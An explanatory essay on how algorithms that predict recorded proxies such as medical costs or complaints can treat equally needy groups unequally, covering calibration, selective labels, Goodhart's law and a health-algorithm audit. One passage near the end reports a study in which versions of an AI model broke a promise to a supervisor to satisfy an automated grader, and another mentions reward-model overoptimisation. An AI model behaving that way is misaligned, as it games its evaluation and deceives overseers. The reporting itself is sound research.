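# Choosing what an algorithm predicts: measurable proxies, hard-to-measure outcomes and equity

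## The problem: algorithms predict what was recorded, not what matters

Hospitals, welfare offices and tax authorities often have to select a few people from many. A health insurer has only enough nurses to monitor a small share of its patients closely, and a benefits agency can investigate only some of its claims. Many such organizations now use predictive algorithms to help them choose. Software fits a formula to past cases, and the formula gives each new case a score. The organization then assigns a nurse or an investigator to the people with high scores.

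The score predicts one column in a database of past cases, such as a year's medical bills or the errors found by earlier checks. Developers choose that column and fit the formula to reproduce it as closely as possible from the other information on file. The column usually exists because somebody once had to pay a bill or close a case. The nurses and investigators want to know who is getting sicker or who is cheating, but the database seldom has a column for that. If the gap between what was recorded and what they want to know is wider for some groups than for others, an accurate forecast can lead to unequal treatment of people with the same need.

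There is a respectable argument for deciding by forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, make it with two toy decisions. A policymaker who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders about an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. With π for the payoff, X₀ for the decision and Y for the outcome, the effect of the decision on the payoff splits into two parts:

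dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The value of the first part depends on Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. An umbrella, for example, is worth more when it rains. The second part includes the decision's effect on Y, so estimating it requires knowing what causes Y. Umbrellas do not change the weather, so in this case the second part is zero and a good forecast is enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as their worked example. Pain and months of recovery come before the benefit, so a patient who dies within the year gains little. They used insurance claims dated before the operation to predict who would die, and estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to eligible people at median risk would avert about 10,500 futile operations. Death is about as well measured as any outcome in a database. The other uses they list, such as finding the best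 teachers, the young people at highest risk and the creditworthy borrowers, have outcomes that are harder to measure. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that want to audit their own algorithms, points out that lenders' files record income but not creditworthiness. Criminal justice data include arrests and convictions, but no direct measure of criminality. The formula above assumes that the Y in the payoff and the Y in the database are the same variable.

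### Ideal target and actual target

Obermeyer and colleagues distinguish between an *ideal target* and an *actual target*. The ideal target is the outcome the decision-maker cares about, whether or not it is recorded. The actual target, which programmers also call the label, is the recorded variable that developers train the algorithm to predict. A *proxy* is a measurable variable that stands in for the ideal target.

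Suppose a city can resurface twenty streets a year and wants to fix the most damaged ones. The ideal target for prediction is road damage, but nobody has surveyed the roads. The city does log every telephone complaint about a pothole, so its analysts train an algorithm to predict how many complaints each street will produce next year, and crews resurface the streets with the highest forecasts. The actual target is therefore complaints. They are a sensible proxy because bad roads produce complaints, but they also depend on whether residents know the number, have time to call and expect the city to respond. If Westside residents report every pothole and Eastside residents report half of theirs, an Eastside street needs twice the damage to get the same priority.

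This is called *label choice bias*, which is unequal treatment of groups that occurs because the actual target departs from the ideal target by different amounts in each group. The departure must differ between groups to meet the definition. If both districts reported half their potholes, the forecast would understate the damage everywhere, but the order of the streets would not change.

The playbook also includes less clear-cut examples from medicine. A clinic that predicts missed appointments may want to know which patients will choose to stay away, but its records show every missed appointment, including those of patients who could not get there. Hospitals use a mobility score to help decide where a patient should go on discharge. The ideal target is whether the person can live at home without help, but the score covers movement and daily activities, and the same physical limitation is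 a greater obstacle for someone with little income. In both cases, the mismatch became visible only after somebody stated the purpose of the decision, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal target expresses a set of values.

### Calibration, and on which outcome

The usual check for unequal treatment compares people with the same score. A score is *calibrated* across groups if people who share it have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With R for the score and Y for the outcome,

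E[Y | R, group 1] = E[Y | R, group 2]

where the left-hand side is the average of Y among members of group 1 who have score R. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compare Black and White patients in this way. (Calibration often has a stricter sense as well, in which the average outcome must equal the score itself.)

The equation doesn't specify what Y is. Suppose one street in Eastside and one in Westside both have a score of 10, and each produces 10 complaints over the next year. With complaints as Y, the averages agree and the score is calibrated. But an engineer who walked the two streets would count 20 potholes in Eastside and 10 in Westside, so with potholes as Y, the averages differ by a factor of two and the same score is miscalibrated. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in a widely used American health algorithm, which was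 calibrated on medical costs but badly miscalibrated on health. A claim that an algorithm "is calibrated" therefore means little without a stated outcome.

An algorithm is difficult to check against the ideal target because nobody recorded that target. An auditor has to find a proxy closer to it and assess how well that proxy captures the concept, a quality social scientists call construct validity. The playbook recommends trying several proxies. Even blood pressure, which clinics measure in much the same way for everyone, is recorded only for patients who come in.

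Calibration also suits some decisions better than others. Obermeyer and colleagues put it first for programmes with few and expensive places, where giving a place to someone who does not need it denies one to someone who does. In an emergency department, a first look at a patient takes little time and overlooking a critical condition can be disastrous, so they give more weight to how often the algorithm misses urgent cases in each group.

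### What equity means

Equity here means that people with equal need are equally likely to get help, and that people whose conduct is the same are equally likely to face a burden such as an investigation.

A rival meaning of equity is *statistical parity*, under which each group receives help at the same rate, whatever its need. If Eastside has half of the city's streets and two thirds of its badly damaged ones, parity sends half of the repairs there, while equity by need sends two thirds. Parity's one real advantage is that nobody has to measure need to apply it, which matters a good deal where every available measure of need is suspect. But it ignores need even when the evidence is good.

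Calibration on need is close to equity by need but not the same. Calibration compares the needs of people in different groups who have the same score, while equity compares the chances of help for people who have the same need. Suppose the city finally surveys its roads, street by street in Westside, but gets only a single average for Eastside. Every Eastside street then gets the district's average as its score. The score is calibrated on damage because it is correct on average, yet the worst street in Eastside stays off the list while an equally bad one in Westside goes to the top. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the various statistical conditions for fairness cannot all hold at once, and they chose calibration because it fitted the way health systems used the score. Failing calibration on need is good evidence that one group faces a higher bar, but an algorithm that passes may still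 have less information about one group than about the other.

### Two neighbouring problems

People often blame unequal results on unrepresentative data, and sometimes they are right. A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's finger and measures how much light the skin absorbs, and an algorithm uses the reading to estimate the oxygen in the blood. It works less well for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues say this is probably because its developers relied mainly on White patients. The algorithm's target is still the right one, since doctors want to know the oxygen level, and a laboratory can check the estimate against a blood sample.

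More and better data can therefore correct an oximeter's errors, and regulators are taking this approach. In draft guidance of January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that manufacturers test on more people and assess skin tone both by eye, against a standard scale, and by calculation. Progress before that had been slow. The trade magazine Sleep Review reported a study in the medical journal JAMA that searched the agency's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, though what a summary mentions is only a proxy for whom the manufacturer tested. More data would not solve the pothole problem, because another ten years of complaints from both districts would improve the forecast of complaints without helping Eastside.

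Obermeyer and colleagues say that in their experience, algorithms that predict the wrong target are far more common than algorithms that predict the right target poorly. Their experience comes from advising dozens of organisations, not from a survey of algorithms in use.

Removing suspect inputs from an algorithm leaves its target unchanged. In discrimination law and computer science, "proxy" often means an input, such as a postcode, that indicates a person's race, and one popular remedy is to remove race and all such proxies. *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023) treats this approach, "blinding", as one of three broad families of fairness principle. But the health algorithm that underrated the needs of Black patients did not use race. Likewise, the city could delete the name of the district from its files, and the algorithm would still rank streets by complaints.

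Leaving group identifiers and sensitive variables out of an algorithm's inputs can also do harm. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that this generally does not remove the disparities that arise from uncertain predictions, and may widen them, because less information makes predictions less certain. If the actual target is close to the ideal one, race or postcode may help the algorithm predict it, so Obermeyer and colleagues tell organisations to examine the target before the inputs. They also want organisations to hold data on race, which an audit needs in order to compare groups. Where none exist, they suggest estimating race from surnames and addresses.

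### Where the idea comes from

The worry about proxies is older than the algorithms. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article by Kerr, describes organisations that reward one thing while wanting another. One insurance company judged how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers wrote in but overpaid customers mostly kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The same company gave outstanding workers a rise of 5% and nearly everyone else 4%, but cancelled the whole rise for anyone absent or late three times in six months, so it got attendance rather than the good work it wanted. The first cause Kerr lists is managers' fascination with an "objective" criterion, something simple that they can count.

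Boettger and Greer (1994) disagree with him in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward which looks inconsistent may be a sensible way to do so. An agency accused of predicting the wrong thing can make a similar argument if it really wants both to save money and to meet need. The dispute is then partly about what the ideal target should be, which data alone cannot settle.

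Two "laws" from the 1970s describe what happens to a number once people act on it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell's law holds that the more a social statistic counts in decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. In one of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that in the early 1970s the formulas linking the demand for money to incomes and interest rates were breaking down in most developed countries, and almost always most sharply for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that he turned this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference, stating that a statistical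 regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. The better-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later rewording.

In all these cases, people react to the measure. The claims clerk overpays, the employment officer picks easy clients, and the banks change what they offer. Label choice bias can arise without any such reaction. In that respect, a closer precedent is *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for new staff. The prison system used size as a proxy for the strength the job required instead of testing for strength, which discriminated against women. The proxy was wrong by different amounts for men and women from the day the prison system adopted it.

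Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) adapted Kerr's title for their paper on algorithms, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. Using examples from health care, they argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than other sources of bias. It is hard to detect because routine checks compare a forecast with the same column the developers trained it on, so the city's forecast of complaints would pass them in both districts.

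## Theory: why accurate prediction of a proxy can produce unequal results

An example with invented numbers shows how a perfect forecast can pass over people who need help. An insurer has two groups of members, A and B, of equal size. Each member has a level of need, N, between 0 and 10. Need is spread evenly over that range in both groups, so neither is sicker than the other, but group B gets less care at the same level of need. A member of group A costs the insurer $1,000 × N a year. A member of group B costs $800 × N, perhaps because the nearest clinic is far away or because time off work is hard to get. The insurer trains an algorithm to predict each member's costs for the next year, and every prediction is exactly right.

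The insurer offers a nurse to every member whose predicted cost is $7,200 or more. Members of group A reach that threshold at a need of 7.2, and 28% of them qualify. Members of group B reach it only at a need of 9, and 10% qualify. The programme therefore covers 19% of all members. If the insurer had filled the same number of places by need, the threshold would have been a need of 8.1 for everyone, and 19% of each group would have qualified.

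With 100 members in each group, the cost rule fills 38 places. It gives nine of them to members of A with needs between 7.2 and 8.1 instead of to nine members of B with needs between 8.1 and 9. The average need of the people enrolled is slightly lower than under the need rule, at 8.84 against 9.05, so a manager who checked only whether the programme was reaching sick people would find little wrong with it.

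### Calibration, more data and stricter selection

The forecast is calibrated on cost, because everyone with a score of $7,200 goes on to cost $7,200. But at any given score, members of B have 1.25 times the need of members of A, a difference that auditors cannot find by comparing forecasts with bills.

More data cannot help either, since the forecast has no error left to remove. Real forecasts do have errors, and Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the damage from missing data with the damage from biased labels. In the training data from seven public datasets, they either removed members of the disadvantaged group or switched some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the algorithms on unaltered data. One dataset records who earns more than $50,000. An algorithm trained on the original data recognised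 high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. Removing every woman from the training data widened the gap to 21 points, as did mislabelling one in five of the high-earning women.

Ceccon and colleagues also found that once a fifth of the favourable labels were wrong, leaving out the disadvantaged group gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons than including it did. That is suggestive at best, because in five of the six the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. They also had to treat the original labels as correct, but in one of the datasets, which is about reoffending, those labels are in doubt.

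The result also depends on the programme's capacity. The table applies the cost rule to the same two groups at three capacities. Under the need rule, each group's share would equal the figure in the first column.

| Places, as a share of all members | Cost cut-off | Lowest need taken in A | Lowest need taken in B | Share of A taken | Share of B taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,444 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 56% | 44% |
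| 19% | $7,200 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 28% | 10% |
| 10% | $8,000 | 8.0 | nobody taken | 20% | 0% |

The gap in spending is 20% in every row, but a member of A is 1.25 times as likely as a member of B to get a place in the first row and 2.8 times as likely in the second. In the third row nobody from B gets a place, because even B's sickest members cost no more than $8,000. An insurer that halves its budget for nurses can therefore make the programme far more unequal without changing the algorithm.

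How fast this happens depends on how need is distributed. Group B disappears completely only because need stops at 10. If need followed a bell curve, the share of group B above the cut-off would shrink faster than the share of group A, but would never reach zero. If need followed a power law, with a long tail of extremely sick people, a group B member's chance of clearing a high cut-off would be the same fraction of a group A member's, however strict the cut-off.

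### When a proxy does no such harm

If each member of both groups cost $800 × N, ranking members by cost would also rank them by need, and the insurer could safely use cost. Any formula would work if it was the same for both groups and cost rose with need. Random errors are more harmful because some sick people miss out through bad luck. But if the errors follow the same pattern in both groups, people with equal need still have equal chances.

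Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turn this into a definition. They begin with proxies that the true outcome helps to cause, as illness causes bills. Such a proxy is unbiased if, among people with the same true outcome, it does not depend on the group:

P(proxy | outcome, group) = P(proxy | outcome)

In the insurer's case, everyone with a need of 9 has a bill of $9,000 in group A and $7,200 in group B, so cost is a biased proxy for need. Other proxies come before the outcome, as high blood pressure comes before a stroke. For these the condition is reversed, so people with the same blood pressure must have the same chance of a stroke whichever group they belong to.

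The definition helps to interpret an audit. For yes-or-no outcomes, Mhasawade and colleagues show that if a score is miscalibrated between groups on an unbiased proxy of the first kind, it must also be miscalibrated on the true outcome. A score that passes this test may still be miscalibrated on the outcome, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. If the proxy is biased, then under some further assumptions, a score that passes on the proxy must be miscalibrated between groups on the outcome. In their simulations, algorithms trained on a biased proxy passed the test on that proxy but failed it on the outcome.

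All this requires at least one proxy that is known to be unbiased, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to find one without expert knowledge of where the data came from. The insurer could correct its forecast by dividing every B member's cost by 0.8, but it would have to measure need to find that number.

### Where the gap comes from

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, see the choice to predict cost as a natural consequence of how institutions produce data, rather than of carelessness. Hospitals and insurers keep records largely to support billing, so developers find billing data.

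Unequal access to care is one reason a label can differ from the ideal target. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for systematic differences between the two and list five sources of it.

| Source | How it arises | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label is a distorted measure of the outcome | Courts use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending |
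| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | A student passes thanks to tutoring, so her record suggests she never needed it |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Courts see re-arrests only among the defendants they released |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people over others | Forecasts of re-arrest are less accurate for groups to whom judges often denied bail |
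| Confounding | Something missing from the file influenced both the past decision and the outcome | A social worker opens a case because of what a caller said on the telephone |

The insurer's example contains only measurement error, which can affect any label. The other four arise only where the decision can change the outcome, and there the umbrella argument for deciding by forecast fails. Tutoring, unlike an umbrella, changes the outcome, so a school deciding who needs a tutor has to predict how each student would do without one. Its records mix students who had tutors with students who did not. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and others showing that a forecast trained on such mixed records underestimates the risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to help. Such a forecast can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues give the example of "zombie predictions" in criminal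 justice, which overestimate risk because they are based on records from before a reform.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend treating the choice of a label as a model in its own right. Developers would first decide how the recorded data relate to the outcome they care about, and only then train an algorithm to predict the result. The first step can't be learned from past data, which don't include the outcome, so it has to rest on stated assumptions. Developers always take this step, though often without noticing. Guerdan and colleagues found that five published methods for combining human and algorithmic judgement rest on the simplest possible assumption, that the label and the outcome are the same.

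Even a label with no measurement error, such as death, can be the wrong target. In the mid-1990s, a neural network trained to predict pneumonia deaths from the records of Pittsburgh-area hospitals rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Tal (2023) explains in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they received such aggressive care. A hospital that allocated beds using these predictions would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

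Tal calls this *target specification bias*. The doctors wanted to know who would die if every patient received the same treatment, but the algorithm predicted who would die given the treatment each patient tended to get. Diagnoses raise the same problem, because who is recorded as having a disease depends partly on who could get tested. Tal argues that better data tends to make this bias more pronounced. The extra care lowered asthmatics' death rate, so a larger and cleaner dataset would show that effect more clearly.

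This overlaps with what Guerdan and colleagues call intervention effects, but Tal puts more weight on how developers report accuracy. The usual scores measure how closely predictions match labels, and users take them as a guide to how accurate the tool will be on their own question. The effect on equity can go either way, since a group will look safer than it is if it received unusually good care in the past, and riskier if it received poor care.

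### Selective labels

*Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for people who were subject to some earlier decision. Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims from Eastside and 1,000 from Westside, and 100 claims in each district contain a serious error. Inspectors check 500 Eastside claims and 100 Westside claims, chosen at random, and find about 50 errors in Eastside and 10 in Westside. A developer who counts every unchecked claim as correct will put the error rate at 5% in Eastside and 1% in Westside. If the agency assigns inspectors using an algorithm trained on those labels, it will send even more of them to Eastside, where they will find even more errors.

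A more careful developer would train the algorithm on the checked claims only and correctly find a 10% error rate in both districts. But that works only because the inspectors chose claims at random. If the Westside inspectors had acted on tips, their 100 checks might have found 40 errors, making Westside's error rate look four times as high as Eastside's. The developer could correct for this by comparing claims with and without a tip, but only if the agency had recorded the tips. This is why Guerdan and colleagues say that selective labels pose the greatest challenge when selection bias is also present.

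Some missing outcomes are easier to recover than others. The agency can inspect a random sample of unchecked claims for errors. But a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done on bail, and a bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted. To find out, they would have to release or lend to some people they would otherwise have jailed or rejected, and wait to see what happened.

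### Why adding information can hurt

Including every available piece of information is a sound way to predict the label, but it can fail for the ideal target. Developers usually include everything because they expect useful items to improve the forecast and the software to ignore useless ones.

Suppose the insurer's files contain a measure of health that tracks need perfectly, but nothing that distinguishes group A from group B. The best available forecast of cost is then $900 × N for everyone. This forecast is wrong for nearly every member, too low in group A and too high in group B, but it ranks people exactly by need. If the insurer adds each member's group to the files, or a postcode that reveals it, the forecast of cost becomes perfect and the inequality in the original example appears.

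Mhasawade and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic health insurance data modelled on real patients. When an algorithm predicted cost without using race, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, while White patients had higher costs. Adding race to the inputs made the groups' costs at a given score roughly equal, which would look like an improvement if fairness were judged on cost, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions.

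Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when this happens. Let T be the true outcome and P the proxy, X the features already in use and Z the feature a developer is thinking of adding. The simple forecast is f₁ = E[P | X], the average of the proxy among people with the same X. The complex forecast, f₂ = E[P | X, Z], uses the extra feature as well. The difference between their squared errors *on the true outcome* is

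E[(f₂ − T)²] − E[(f₁ − T)²] = (E[Var(P | X)] − E[Var(P | X, Z)]) − 2 E[Cov(f₂, T | X)]

The part in brackets is the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among people with the same X, the complex forecast moves in the same direction as the true outcome. If it moves in the opposite direction, the right-hand side is positive and the complex forecast is worse. Moving in the same direction is not always enough, because the extra feature helps only if twice the covariance exceeds the improvement on the proxy.

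For a single feature that enters the forecast linearly, this implies leaving the feature out if, given the other features, it tends to rise with the proxy but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse. The same applies to a feature that helps predict the proxy but, given the other features, has no correlation with the true outcome.

The same feature can be associated with a higher risk of arrest and a lower risk of offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this with two people who have the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. He has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences to build up a given arrest record where there are more police. If where people live has little effect on their behaviour, he will probably commit fewer in future too. But he is more likely to be arrested again, because his neighbourhood is still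 heavily policed. Adding the neighbourhood to a forecast of arrests therefore raises his score, even though his risk of offending is probably lower.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. The records show later arrests but not later crimes, so the researchers simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. When they assumed that people arrested in high-policing areas were less likely to offend again than people elsewhere of the same age and with the same arrest record, the forecast without the neighbourhood was better. When they assumed these people were instead sufficiently more likely to offend again, the forecast with the neighbourhood was better, but the arrest data can't show which assumption is right.

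Their health example, which uses a recorded measure of need, is more informative. They trained two algorithms to predict future medical costs, again on synthetic data. One used all 150 available predictors, and the other used 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They counted patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller algorithm enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients. The number of recorded diseases is itself a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose a disease before it is recorded.

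The smaller algorithm's success is compatible with the finding in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* that leaving out sensitive variables can do harm, because the two results rest on different assumptions about the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that more information generally helps when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. The risk comes from features that affect the label by some route other than the true outcome. Similarly, Ceccon and colleagues found in their experiments that mislabelling did the most damage in datasets whose other features made group membership easy to infer.

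The rule is hard to apply because a developer can calculate a feature's correlation with the proxy but usually doesn't know its correlation with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of people, which may be too few to train an algorithm but enough to choose its inputs. If that isn't possible, a developer can try a range of assumptions, as the researchers did with the arrests.

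### Types of Goodhart effect

In the insurer's example, the harm to group B grew as selection became stricter. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) study this kind of deterioration in general in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and describe four ways optimising a measure can break its link with the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only that the measure be inexact. In the simplest model, the measure is the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores also favors people whose noise happens to be high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the noise follow normal curves of equal width, someone 4 points above average on the measure will typically be only 2 points above average on the goal. People with higher scores still tend to do better on the goal, but by less than their scores suggest.

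That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top scores. This is a problem for a programme that has room only for the highest-scoring cases, because their scores are then the least trustworthy.

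Label choice bias most resembles a variant of Goodhart's law described by Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the measure depends on both the goal and an additional cause that is ignored. Medical cost depends on both need and access to care, so an insurer that selects people with high costs is selecting partly for good access. Unlike ordinary noise, access varies systematically between groups, so one group bears most of the error.

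*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the outcome no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate on ordinary days but reads too low above its design limit will mislead anyone who uses it to study storm damage. The insurer would have a similar problem if its policies capped annual payments, because its sickest members would all appear to cost the same.

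In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between the proxy and the outcome it stands for. A teacher who alters pupils' marks, for example, raises the measure without changing what the pupils have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models trained against an automated judge, offers a subtler case. If informative answers tend to be long, the judge may learn to favour length, and the model then produces longer answers that are no better.

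*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The employment office whose staff picked the easiest clients is another example. So would be a hospital that learned that high bills get its patients a nurse and raised its bills in response. Such responses could make the insurer's forecast even more unfair.

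In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the language models in its experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies. Recent work on *reward-seeking* suggests that this is no longer true of newer models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An automated grader scores such a model's work, so the grader's judgement is a proxy for what the developers want. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents, some describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and others a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave the copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training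 on the completion documents and 9% after training on the honesty documents. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The finding doesn't carry over to an insurer's cost formula, which has no beliefs about how anyone will judge it. But it extends the theory by showing that optimisation against a proxy can produce a system that knowingly pursues the proxy, and that good scores on the proxy cannot reveal this.

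### Optimising an incomplete objective

An objective can also go wrong by leaving something out, even if it measures everything else perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how much harm this can do. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of attributes are feasible. She gives a machine an objective that covers fewer than L attributes, and the machine keeps increasing that objective for as long as it can.

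Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designer sets the machine to maximise revenue plus engagement, which are easier to measure. Utility rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. But the machine keeps increasing revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two. If diversity and well-being can fall to zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

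As long as an attribute omitted from the machine's objective is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it a little and use the freed resources for something in the objective. If this process settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective is certain to be disastrous. They assume that for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is *compact*. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any increasing objective that omits at least one attribute and for any u, however low, full optimisation drives utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds whatever method the machine uses. Conversely, without compactness, some incomplete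 objective can be optimised to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the objective never changes, the optimisation never stops, and at least one neglected attribute can fall very low. An insurer that picks 19% of its members once a year from a fixed list is optimising much less intensively. An agency that redesigns its services every year to reduce predicted cost would come closer to these conditions than one that uses the forecast for a single round of enrolment. The theorem also concerns one person's total utility, so it does not directly apply to fairness between groups. It becomes relevant if the decision-maker values the health of each group separately and the objective captures one group's health much better than the other's.

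Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to prevent the machine from changing any attribute outside its objective. This removes the problem in theory, but it is hard to do when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. The other is to revise the objective at regular intervals to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. Each revision then brings an improvement, as long as the machine wastes no resources and the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up. With both remedies together, the process converges on the best feasible state. But somebody has to observe the attributes the objective leaves out in order to revise it. The insurer would have to check group B's health from time to time, even though it chose to predict cost because it had no record of health.

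## An audit from the inside: medical costs standing in for health needs

Unlike the insurer in that example, the hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* had its patients' medical records as well as their bills, so Obermeyer and colleagues could compare patients' predicted costs with their health. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), they were originally studying the effects of extra-care programmes on patients when routine checks of the data showed that Black patients generally had lower risk scores than equally sick White patients.

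Most researchers who study commercial algorithms can't see the training data or the target, so if they find that a product treats two groups differently, they have to guess why. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health and costs. They finished their analysis before they contacted the manufacturer, which paid them nothing.

### The programme and its algorithm

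The hospital used the scores to help choose patients for *high-risk care management*, a programme that gives people with complicated illnesses care from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their regular doctors to try to prevent a crisis. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools for choosing these patients to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. That figure covers all such tools, and this algorithm was one of the largest.

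The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to forecast each patient's total medical costs in the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital ranked its patients by score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent information about the patient to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

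The study covers primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White with no other race or ethnicity. The researchers treated each calendar year of a patient's records as a separate observation, giving about 100,000 patient-years. Some 71% of the patients had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

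### Equal costs, unequal health

Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and uncomplicated diabetes was nearly three times as common among them. Yet a comparison of average scores would not have revealed a problem, because the average Black patient's score was at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient's at the 50th. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so anyone who judged the programme by statistical parity would have said that it favoured them.

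The researchers therefore compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that their later costs were close. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If anything, the algorithm slightly underestimated what Black patients would cost.

Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Clinical and laboratory measurements also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage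 points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that differences of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

Both results follow from a gap in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Part of that gap arose because the two groups had different illnesses, and it shrank to $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions.

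Spending also differed by type of care. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They averaged more emergency visits a year than White patients (0.35 against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits. One would expect this pattern if Black patients were getting care later in an illness, although the averages alone can't prove it.

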